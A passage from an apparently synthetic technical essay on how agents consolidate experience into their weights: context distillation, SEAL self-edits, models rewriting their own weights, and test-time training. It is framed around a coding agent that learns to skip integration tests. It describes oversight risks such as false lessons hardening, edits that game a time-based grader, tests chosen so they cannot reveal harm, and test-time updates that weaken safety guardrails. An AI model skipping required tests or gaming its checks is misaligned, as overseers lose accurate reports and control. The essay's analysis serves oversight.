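Before training, a person can read everything the teacher will have in its context. The longest set of notes would be about 12,000 words, or an hour's reading. But in every row of the table, the trained student did better than the original model with the notes in its context. The gap was much larger in a separate test with a system prompt for classifying harmful content, where Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.5% with the prompt in its context and 83.1% after OPCD.

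Snell and colleagues treated the teacher's score as generally an upper limit on the student's. Ye and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the additional problems in the consolidation stage, which the original model never trained on. If so, part of what the student learned came from practice under the teacher's scoring and is not in the notes, so even someone who approved every line of them would not have a full description of the update.

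Nothing guarantees that the notes are true, either. The unfiltered setting used no ground-truth labels, so a false lesson could get through. One of the Frozen Lake notes that Ye and colleagues print wrongly describes the squares marked H, which are holes, as walls. It also tells the player to avoid them, so the mistake probably did little damage. Tuesday's note would get through just as easily, and instructions to leave out details of the particular interaction would encourage the model to drop the demonstration. Filtering by score could also miss this note, as the nightly test set could.

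A rise in scores is also weak evidence that the notes were right. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) studied a close relative of OPCD in which the teacher is given the correct solution to the student's problem. They replaced it with the solution to a different problem. On the AIME 2024 contest, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with the right solutions and 55.8% after training with the mismatched ones. In another test, Qwen3-4B's teacher was given the same worked example throughout, and the student scored 35.8%. When they added an error that changed the example's final answer, the student scored 36.0%.

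The text in the teacher's context still mattered. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 23.2% to 5.2% when the worked example was 1 + 1, and to 18.7% with physics solutions. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical solution changes how the teacher writes, and that much of the gain comes from the student learning to write the same way. They ran each condition only once, so the small differences mean little.

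There is some independent support. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites another group that found gains without solutions to the target problem. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included mismatched solutions in a comparison of training methods. Across eight mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 31.8% to 42.3% with mismatched solutions and to 42.4% with OPCD. On programming problems, mismatched solutions gave no gain, but OPCD added less than one point.

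### Behaviour that the student never produces

OPCD's built-in weakness is that the teacher can only score what the student writes. Hao and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts. On problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time, OPCD beat training on the teacher's answers. On problems the model never solved, training on the teacher's answers helped a lot and OPCD barely helped. They then taught models invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. Training on the teacher's answers worked quickly at every length, but OPCD learned the shortest answers first and the longest last. The teacher's scores for the end of an answer help little until the student starts to produce the beginning.

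Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, work out the size of the effect for a choice between two options. Let p be the student's probability of one option and q the teacher's. The log-odds of a probability, written logit p, is ln(p/(1 − p)). Leaving out constants, training pushes the student's log-odds by

reverse KL: p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

forward KL: q − p

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, reverse KL gives a push of 0.64 and forward KL gives a similar push of 0.60. If the student almost never takes the option, say p = 0.001 with q still at 0.9, reverse KL gives a push of only 0.009, while forward KL gives 0.899, about a hundred times stronger.

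This could protect a student from a teacher's mistakes. Li and colleagues trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error the students almost never made before training. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. But reverse KL often only delayed the error. In a run five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students learned it. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs learned it within the 42 steps. These teachers had the error in their weights, not in notes, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

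The coding agent skipped the integration tests on Tuesday, before any training on the matter, so it already does this at least occasionally. By this account, reverse KL would offer little protection against the false lesson. Testing might also miss the damage. The Qwen3 students looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but made the error at the teacher's rate when their answers were sampled at random. A test that runs each task once with greedy decoding could therefore miss an agent that skips the integration tests one time in five. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that on-policy distillation can pass on hidden traits.

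Training on the teacher's answers has worked best for agents, whose tasks are long and often too hard for the untrained student. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* by Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), an agent attempted each of 749 software tasks several times and kept a record of its attempts. It solved 5.3% of the tasks without the records and 76.4% with the relevant record in its context. After context distillation, it solved 51.4% without any records, compared with 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same records.

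Gou and colleagues gave the teacher a condensed version of a whole record and had it write what it would do next at each point in that record. The student learned to produce the same decision from the history up to that point. The method didn't carry out the teacher's decisions, so it needed no new runs of the software. On two text adventure games, it kept 96.7% and 98.4% of the gain from having the records in context. A version that used the student's own outputs and reverse KL kept 9.1% and 0.4%.

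On the software tasks, the student fell short of its teacher, keeping about 65% of the gain. Some of that gain probably came from recalling particular fixes, because the test used the same tasks as the records. On 494 new tasks, the student improved from 4.6% to 8.8%.

Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model reviews its own attempt, with feedback on the result, and marks the passage that went wrong. The teacher rewrites only that passage, continuing from what the student had written before it, and the student trains on the rewritten part. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 18.0% to 52.4% with this method and to 23.4% with OPCD. On simulated household tasks, it rose from 22.9% to 33.1% with this method and to 24.4% with OPCD. If the program saved each marked passage with its note, an overseer could see where the model thought a lesson applied.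 Tuesday's session would probably yield no correction, because the feedback on it was favourable.

### Repeated rounds

An agent that consolidates nightly would repeat this process many times. Gou and colleagues ran five rounds on six text adventures, clearing the collected experience after each round, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop for models in use, in which each updated model goes back to its users and its new sessions supply the notes for the next update. Better models are expected to produce better sessions, and therefore better notes.

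The loop could also reinforce an error. After a few nights, the coding agent's logs might contain a dozen sessions without an integration run, most with no complaint from the user. A model extracting lessons from those logs would have far more evidence for the false lesson than Tuesday's single note provided.

The original note might be gone by then. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), an agent learns skills for writing better prompts for an image generator, and OPCD then trains the generator to work without the improved prompts. The generator's average score on four benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 65.1. The system then clears the skills and the episode records and insights behind them, so that the agent can learn new skills suited to the updated generator. Clearing them makes sense for performance,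 since old skills take up context and may no longer help, but it also deletes the most readable account of what the generator learned.

### When the notes come back

A developer might instead keep supplying the notes after training, as an agent would if it trained every night and still searched its episodic store. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of models and tasks after on-policy context distillation. In eight of them, returning the notes lowered accuracy and often turned right answers into wrong ones, even though the notes contained only what the student had supposedly learned already. In some of the others the notes still helped, which suggests that the student hadn't fully absorbed them.

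After training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.8% on a medical multiple-choice test without its system prompt and 65.3% with it. Before training, it had scored 73.2% with the same prompt. When the prompt was restored, the trained model missed 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The highest such rate was on Frozen Lake, where Qwen3-4B lost 41.2% of the games with notes that it had won without them. Part of this is probably chance, because the model's moves were sampled at random and it played each game only once with notes and once without. The medical test avoided this problem by using greedy decoding.

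The OPCD formula suggests an explanation. It compares the student without notes to the teacher with notes, and no term covers the student with notes. Training changes the weights that the student uses in both situations but controls the result in only one of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which they call No-Context Anchoring:

β × KL( student without notes ‖ student with notes )

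The gradient of this term flows only through the student with notes, so training moves the student's behaviour with notes towards its behaviour without them. This reduced the rate at which notes turned correct answers into wrong ones in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical test, the rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. Each combination was trained only once.

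The fix lowers performance when the notes are still useful. When Qwen3-1.7B learned Frozen Lake from a larger teacher, it won 86.5% of games with the notes after ordinary OPCD, but only 70.1% after training with the extra loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the distilled models back only the original notes, so their results don't show how a model responds to a corrected note. If the user replaced Tuesday's note with an instruction to run the integration tests every time, the agent would be in a situation that the OPCD loss never covered. The extra loss might make the agent more likely to ignore the correction, because it trains the agent to behave the same with or without notes.

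## Models that write their own training data or weight changes

In replay and context distillation, a developer decides how sessions become training examples and how the training runs. Other methods let the model make some of these decisions. A self-edit is training data, training settings or a direct weight change that a model produces for its own update. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, and the Dreaming phase of the sleep system extends it. They compare SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading them.

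### How SEAL learns to write self-edits

In the main experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B has to absorb a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it. A prompt asks the model to list implications of the passage, and this list is the self-edit. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then tests the updated model on the questions. Training uses two nested loops:

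```
for each of 2 rounds:                                  # outer loop
    best_edits = []
    for each of 50 passages:
        for each of 5 attempts:
            edit = model lists implications of the passage
            for each of 3 random seeds:
                copy = fine-tune(model, passage + edit)    # inner update
                score = accuracy of copy on the questions, without the passage
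                discard copy
        add (passage, edit with the best average score) to best_edits
    model = fine-tune(model, best_edits)
```

During training, the inner update puts one passage into the weights, and the program discards the updated weights after scoring them. The outer loop keeps only the skill of writing useful self-edits. After this training, the model writes a self-edit for each new passage. The program then fine-tunes the model on that self-edit and keeps the updated weights.

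A self-edit's score depends on a whole fine-tuning run, so the score gives no gradient for the self-edit's wording. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and found them unstable, so they had the model imitate only the best of its five attempts.

Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to fine-tune and test a model each time. One round needs 750 evaluations, or about six hours on two H100 processors. If the coding agent trained this way on 20 sessions a night, it would need 300 evaluations, which would take two and a half to four hours. If each evaluation also included the forty-minute integration suite, the suite alone would take 200 hours, so a developer would have a strong reason to leave it out, even though it is the one test that could expose the false lesson.

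### What the self-edits achieved

The table gives the percentage of 974 questions that the model answered correctly without the SQuAD passages. The first column of results is for a separate update on each passage, and the second is for a single training run on all 200 passages.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
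| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so an agent that trained on its raw logs might also learn little from them. SEAL's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1 in the first column could easily be chance, but a model with seven billion weights still matched a much larger one.

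The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4%, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of training with the rewriting prompt raised the score to 55.6%. Across five prompts, training added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to solve ARC puzzles from a few worked examples. The self-edit was a short list of settings: which rotations, reflections and other variations of the examples to train on, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which tokens to count in the loss. Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on 11 puzzles and tested it on the eight mentioned earlier with the sleep method. With the examples in context and no update, the model solved none of them. Its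 self-edits succeeded in 20% of attempts before SEAL training and 72.5% after. With the best settings people had found by hand, it solved all eight, as expected from how the researchers had picked the puzzles.

### Eight edits in a row

An agent that learns every night has to retain what it learned on earlier nights. Zweiger and colleagues tested whether SEAL could do this by updating the model on one passage at a time and retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as updates accumulated, but it didn't collapse. The test covered eight updates, which at one per night is just over a week of training. SEAL's reward doesn't account for forgetting, and the test used no method to prevent it, such as replay.

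*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL. Before a new adapter is merged, the gate measures how much the update damages the model's answers to questions about earlier passages, called anchors. If the damage exceeds a set limit, the gate searches for the largest fraction of the update that stays within it, and rejects the update if that fraction is too small. Hoy and Celik tested lost accuracy, lost confidence and KL divergence from the old model as measures of damage. The accuracy gate gave the largest total improvement over sequences of eight edits. Their main results compare the three gates with each other, not with ungated merging, and report the better of two evaluations for each gate, so it is hard to tell how much forgetting a gate prevents.

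Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, put forgetting into the reward. Their model receives a passage and names up to ten of its own layers to update. A frozen model already trained with SEAL supplies the training text. The reward for a choice of layers is

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

During training, the program tries ten choices for each passage and keeps the best. Wang, Gupta and colleagues report better learning and better retention than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. The model learned to pick only a few layers, mostly ones where small weight changes have a large effect on the loss.

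Both methods could make a false lesson harder to correct. STABLE uses each passage the model has learned as an anchor for later updates. Suppose Tuesday's note was one of those passages, paired with a question about whether the user minds skipped integration tests. The gate would then protect the answer "no". If an update on Friday taught the agent that the user does mind, the gate would treat the changed answer as forgetting and might shrink or reject the update. The second term of the reward above would penalise the correction for the same reason.

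### Editing the weights directly

SEAL still needs gradient descent to turn text into weight changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed that step by having a model write code that changes its own weights. Their experiments used a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. Researchers at MIT had already used one model, GPT-6 Astra, to edit a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Changing 0.016% of the small model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

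A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. On each turn, the model can do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or changes a copy of its weights;
- answer practice problems with the edited copy, the unedited one or both;
- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

It gets 200 code runs and 20 requests in total across the other two kinds. The software blocks gradients and optimisers. It also rejects changes to the input and output layers, and edits that only multiply a whole matrix by a constant, because these would act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words. The instructions forbid an edit that simply makes the model stop thinking early on every problem.

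To compare the two versions, a paired test gives them the same problems with the same random seeds:

change = average over problems of (share correct with the edit − share correct without it)

Pairing removes the noise caused by some problems being harder than others. Some noise remains because the same weights and seed can produce a different answer on a second run.

In one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the two groups differed most, and its tests mostly showed harm. It then moved to layer 8 and took the difference between the average hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction u. The model changed both matrices W through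 which the layer writes its output:

new W = W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

If one of these matrices produces the output (10, 4) and u is (1, 0), the edit changes the output to (9.5, 4). The part along u shrinks by 5% and the rest stays the same.

On 39 practice problems, the edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model had used the practice problems to find the edit, which probably explains part of the difference between the two gains.

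### A check before submission

Fan and colleagues then reserved 300 practice problems that the session couldn't access, so that the model couldn't tune its edit to them. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits, withdrew two after the check, and found nothing worth keeping in the other three sessions.

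The model achieved the largest gain, 6.6 points on the 490 new problems, by adding 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, rather than by weakening a direction. These layers carry a running summary of the text so far. The model's explanation was that the change makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which could account for the whole gain.

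Another submitted edit did use a direction that separated finished from unfinished answers, at layer 63, and gained 4.0 points. It subtracted five times the output's component along that direction, which reversed the component and made it four times as large. The third edit gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The check did not reliably predict the size of the gain. It gave the same result, 2.5 points, for the edit that gained 0.5 points on new problems and the one that gained 6.6. The gains also did not accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order of gain, which Fan and colleagues describe as a model that keeps getting better over the eight sessions.

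In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and limited extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. When the researchers changed only the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0%. When they changed only the other 19, the copy solved one problem out of 200. The model had found the fault but wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, and its unnecessary changes lowered the repaired copy's accuracy by 22 points.

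Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The two-billion-weight model never made an edit, and 90% of its code runs failed when it worked on its own weights. The four-billion model kept adding random changes even though every test showed that they had reduced its accuracy to zero, and it removed them only at the end. The nine-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they analysed only one session per task for each of the smaller models.

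Direct editing of this kind corrects failures but does not store episodes. After the 6.6-point edit, the model finishes more answers, but its weights hold no record of the practice problems. The MIT group's experiments also suggest a limit on which failures direct editing can correct. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»*, the same approach brought no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeated itself, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. The coding agent might use direct editing to stop running the same command over and over, but it couldn't learn which test database the payment module needs this way.

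### What a person can read afterwards

SEAL's self-edits are ordinary sentences. Unlike the rewritten examples in the nightly cycle, a list of implications would probably state the false lesson outright, in a line such as "This user does not mind if integration tests are skipped". A person could find that line with a search and delete it before training.

Reading the text reveals much less about what the model learned from it. The implications written by the untrained model and by SEAL could all look reasonable to a reader, but the untrained model's raised accuracy to 39.7% and SEAL's raised it to 47.0%, which still left more than half of the questions answered wrong. Someone who found the false line in last week's training file would have to test the agent to know whether the line had any effect. A reader can learn even less from the self-edits for ARC, since they contain only settings.

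A direct edit can leave a shorter and more exact record. "Add 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers" describes the whole change, and anyone with both checkpoints could confirm it by subtracting one from the other. The edit at layer 8 has a one-line formula, but the formula includes u, a list of thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret without the 40 answers it came from. Fan and colleagues suggest that people could read, compare and undo such changes the way programmers do with code.

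The model also gives a reason for each edit, and the reason can be wrong, as it was for the 19 undamaged matrices. A complete description of the change doesn't show its side effects. The 6.6-point edit affects 48 layers that the model uses for every task, and Fan and colleagues report its results only on mathematics problems. An overseer would still have to test whether the edit changed how the model writes code or follows instructions.

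### Who chooses the lesson and its test

In the SEAL experiments, people choose the passages, the dataset supplies the questions and reference answers, and the model chooses only how to restate the material. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also has the model design the template for its self-edits. The best version performed nearly as well as the strongest human-written template.

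A coding agent's logs don't come with questions, but Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while it still has the text in its context. From Tuesday's log, it might write a question about whether this user minds skipped integration tests and wrongly give "no" as the correct answer. The program would then reinforce whichever self-edit taught that false lesson most effectively. One version of Wang, Gupta and colleagues' reward needs no questions, but it rises with the probability the updated model assigns to the log, whether or not the log is true. Questions written by the user would solve this problem, but only if the user thought to ask about integration tests.

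In direct editing, people choose the subject, the practice problems and the grading program. The model chooses which cause to pursue, what to change, which practice problems to test the change on, and whether to submit it. The nine-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't have shown any loss of accuracy. The check on reserved problems takes some of that choice away from the model.

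Tuesday's false lesson probably wouldn't enter the weights this way, because the session starts from failures and the user had approved Tuesday's work. But the same behaviour could arise from the grading. Suppose the grader marks any task that takes more than an hour as a failure. Many failed sessions would include a forty-minute integration run, so a direction that separates failed from successful sessions might partly represent running the tests. Weakening that direction would produce an agent that finishes on time more often because it skips the tests. The edit would be correctly recorded as reducing overruns, and a paired test with the same grader would confirm it. Deleting Tuesday's note wouldn't restore the tests, since the edit never depended on the note.

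Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every new version for safety as well as task performance, and having a person approve it before use.

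## Test-time training and adapters generated from session records

A person can approve every new version of an agent only if the agent has distinct versions. Nightly training produces one each night. Test-time training updates some of the model's weights during use, on the text the model is processing, and can make more than a hundred updates in one long session. In another approach, a second network takes the sessions as input and generates an adapter, without any training when the sessions come in.

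### Training on the text as it arrives

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one, using intermediate results stored in a key-value cache. This full attention gives the model nearly lossless access to its context, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TTT-E2E, a method that limits attention to a sliding window of the latest 8,000 or so tokens and relies on weight updates to retain information from earlier text.

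The model reads a batch of 1K tokens, predicting each one from those before it. The program then takes one gradient step and moves on to the next batch:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (1/b) Σ_t ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

Here W_i stands for the weights after batch i, η is the learning rate, b is the number of tokens in a batch, and the sum covers the tokens in batch i. The loss ℓ_t is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to token t, so unlikely tokens have a high loss. Nobody has to write training examples, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. A text of 128K tokens produces 128 updates. Once the model has generated a full batch of tokens, the program trains it on those too.

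Suppose a coding session's first 20,000 tokens use the payment module's naming convention a hundred times. By token 60,000 those lines have left the attention window, but the weight updates have made names that follow the convention more likely, so the agent may keep using them. The window has to be at least as long as a batch, because a token affects the weights only once its batch is complete.

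An ordinary pretrained model makes a poor starting point for this. Pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they stand, whereas TTT-E2E needs weights that predict well after some updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore add an outer training loop. The program takes a training text, runs the updates on it as if the model were in use, averages the losses along the way, and adjusts the starting weights W_0 to lower that average:

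L(W_0) = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

T is the number of tokens in the text, and the inner sum again covers batch i. Each W_{i−1} depends on W_0 through the gradient steps between them, so the program has to compute gradients of gradients.

A model with one weight w shows why the starting point matters. It may receive text A, with a loss of (w − 1)², or text B, with a loss of 4(w − 3)². Ordinary training on both gives w = 2.6, where the losses are 2.56 and 0.64. The model then takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1/8, on whichever text it receives. From w = 2.6, the step reduces the loss on B to zero but the loss on A only to 1.44. From w = 1, the loss on A is already zero, and the step reduces the loss on B from 16 to zero. So w = 1 is the better start, although its average loss before the update is much higher. The real method wouldn't move the starting weight quite as far as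 1, because the loss it averages includes the first batch, which the model predicts before any update.

In a small experiment on 128-token texts, test-time updates helped a model without attention layers only slightly when it started from ordinary weights. When it started from prepared weights, it performed nearly as well as a model with full attention.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. During use, TTT-E2E updates only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Tandon and colleagues varied the number of updated blocks in a 24-block model and found that updating the last one or three wasn't enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model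 learned in pretraining. This layer has the same role as the frozen weight w in the two-weight replay example.

### What the updated weights retain

The largest test used models with three billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens and evaluated on books. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs that compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, fell behind full attention as the context grew towards 128K tokens. TTT-E2E kept the same small lead over full attention at every length and processed a 128K-token input 2.7 times as fast.

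Memory explains only part of that lead, since most of it comes from the early part of the text and some is present in the first 1K tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs one set of weights that suits every position in the text, while their model's weights need to suit only the current batch. The results at 128K tokens are better evidence of memory, because the model still keeps pace with full attention there while its own attention covers only a sixteenth of the text.

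TTT-E2E does not retain exact details. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find a short string hidden in a long, unrelated text. At 128K tokens, full attention found a pass-key 99% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. For a long random identifier, the figures were 64% and 3%. A model with the same attention window and no test-time training did no worse, at 7% and 5%. The window is 8K tokens, about 6% of the text, so TTT-E2E seems to have found the pass-key only when it was inside the window. The pattern holds at other lengths, such as 64K tokens, where the window covers 12.5% of the text and TTT-E2E succeeded 13% of the time.

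Tandon and colleagues expected this, because compression drops details that look irrelevant. The coding agent's updates might preserve the general style of a codebase but lose the name of the test database.

TTT-E2E's other weakness is that it trains slowly, because it has to compute gradients of gradients. At 8K tokens, the length at which most pretraining happens, it took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention. Later methods try to fit test-time training to existing model designs. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one, In-Place TTT, that updates feed-forward matrices the model already has.

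### Updates during an agent's session

Unlike a book, an agent's session changes in response to the model training on it, because each update alters what the agent does next, and the record of what it did becomes the next training text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied this loop on simulated household tasks and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. Their program updates a LoRA adapter every five steps, training it on the agent's latest output, the environment's latest response, or a summary of progress.

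The loop helps while the agent keeps finding new information. When the agent is stuck, however, it repeats itself, and training on the repetition makes it more likely to continue. Failed episodes showed an early and lasting rise in overlap between one update text and the next. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of repeated phrases in the loss:

weight of a token = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f))

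where f is the highest number of times that any short phrase containing the token has appeared in earlier updates. If the coding agent has already trained three times on "integration tests skipped, as agreed", the fourth appearance counts for a quarter, unless the minimum w_min is higher. The first appearance still counts in full.

On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without updates, 53.1% with unfiltered updates on its own output, and 55.7% with the reduced weights. The benefit of the reweighting is uncertain because the last two results each have a standard error of more than one percentage point. The largest gain on SWE-bench Lite was 4.9 points, and the updates nearly doubled the running time. Most of the improvement came on tasks that the model could already sometimes solve, so the method seems to keep an agent from drifting off task more than it teaches the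 agent anything new.

Test-time updates can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, as Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*.

### Several passes before the cache is cleared

TTT-E2E takes only one gradient step on each batch. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model benefits from going over the same text several times before losing direct access to it. Their system is different from the similarly named one that uses Knowledge Seeding and Dreaming, and they changed their paper's original title to avoid confusion.

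Their models combine attention layers with layers that hold a matrix S of fast weights, which change as the model processes text. In its simplest form, the update for each token is

S_t = α S_{t−1} + β v kᵀ

The model uses the current token to compute everything on the right except the old matrix. The vector k acts as a label, and v is the content stored under it. The number α sets how much of the old matrix survives, and β sets how strongly the new content is written. If S starts empty and the model stores v = (2, 3) under k = (1, 0) with β close to 1, a later query of (1, 0) returns roughly (2, 3), and a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). Because the matrix has a fixed size, later entries blur earlier ones.

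When the context window is full, the model goes through the window's contents N times, refining S on each pass. The program then clears the cache, and the model has to answer later questions from S in a single pass. The model takes no gradient steps during use. Training has already adjusted the layers so that what they write into S helps with later answers.

In one task, the model read four strings of 24 bits, with the cache cleared after each. It then had to give what the first bit of each string would be after 32 steps of Rule 110, a procedure that rewrites a string according to neighbouring bits. A model with one pass got all four answers right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to above 30%. The amount to store was the same each time, so the extra passes must have helped the model compute something before the cache was cleared.

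The effect also appeared in pretrained models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic word problems. On problems with six operations, Ouro 1.4B improved from 41.9% with one pass to 61.5% with four, and Jet-Nemotron 2B improved from 74.2% with one pass to 81.2% with six. The gains were smaller with eight operations, where Ouro rose from 21.0% to 27.2% and Jet-Nemotron from 35.1% to 38.8%. These tests put the question before the text, which showed the models what was relevant, but an agent consolidating a day's work doesn't have the question in advance. A separate graph task withheld the questions until the text was no longer available, and more passes still helped with longer chains of reasoning. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to N.

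This kind of memory could be hard for an overseer to check. Lee and colleagues point out that a model could solve the Rule 110 task by simulating all 32 steps during the offline passes and storing only the resulting bit. The fast weights would then hold a conclusion without the string it came from. A coding agent that worked this way might retain "skip the integration tests" from a session but discard the demonstration that explained it, without writing a sentence that a person could check.

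*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to ordinary transformers and real text. On unfamiliar code, a model with four passes matched one without the extra passes while using 2.39 times fewer tokens of context. This version keeps the full context and refines the key-value cache instead of fast weights, so it is further from consolidation than the original.

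### Temporary and lasting updates

All these methods change the model in response to experience, but most of the changes don't outlast the session. Lee and colleagues set the fast weights to zero at the start of each training sequence. TTT-E2E, whose updates they describe as temporary, begins each new text from the same W_0. Wang, Hao and colleagues discard the adapter after each episode. *ReTTT* (2026), another method for agents, clears both its adapter and the written notes it trains the adapter on.

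Lasting consolidation requires the changed weights to persist into the next session. One can check by opening a new session with an empty context and no access to the memory store. If an earlier session still affects what the agent does, the agent has consolidated it. By this standard, TTT-E2E as tested is a way of reading long texts rather than a form of lasting consolidation, because its weight changes don't carry over to the next session. A false lesson in the updated layers could affect the rest of that session, but not later ones.

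The same update rule would produce lasting memory if a developer left out the reset. Tandon and colleagues are clearly interested in this, since people don't reset their minds between problems. They cite an experiment in which a robot controller training on its own video stream improved much more without resets.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when updates persist, weights can drift or collapse, and what a model learned from one user can leak into another's sessions. It recommends deciding whether to keep updates based on how closely one task relates to the next and how much damage a lasting bad update would do. The coding agent is a difficult case under these criteria because having one user and one codebase favours keeping updates, but a single wrong lesson about testing could affect every later release.

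Discarding temporary weights doesn't always remove their effects. Suppose an adapter trained during a session leads the agent to skip the tests three more times, and the adapter is deleted at midnight. The log still contains those three episodes. If nightly training uses the log, the permanent update will be based partly on behavior the adapter caused.

Memory stored through lasting weight changes also fades. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained an agent on its sessions through on-policy distillation. The agent correctly answered 59.9% of questions about the newest material and 32.4% of questions about material 80 sessions old. On recent sessions, it beat the original model with extracted notes in its context, which scored 51.9%. Beyond roughly twenty sessions, retrieval was better. The trained model also invented values for attributes the dataset never mentioned, such as salaries and body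 weights, and gave different answers to the same question at different times. Adding training questions whose correct answer was "unknown" taught it to decline to answer.

### An adapter from a second network

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce lasting updates without gradient steps. Doc-to-LoRA, for example, takes a document and generates a LoRA adapter for a frozen language model in a single forward pass.

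This works for one document, but an agent accumulates sessions, and separate adapters are hard to merge. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared adapters for different documents. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning pointed in nearly unrelated directions, while those from hypernetworks were strongly aligned. They got better results by merging the hypernetwork's intermediate representations and producing one adapter from the result.

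Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, instead keep one running state and update it after every session. Their system, CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory), works as follows:

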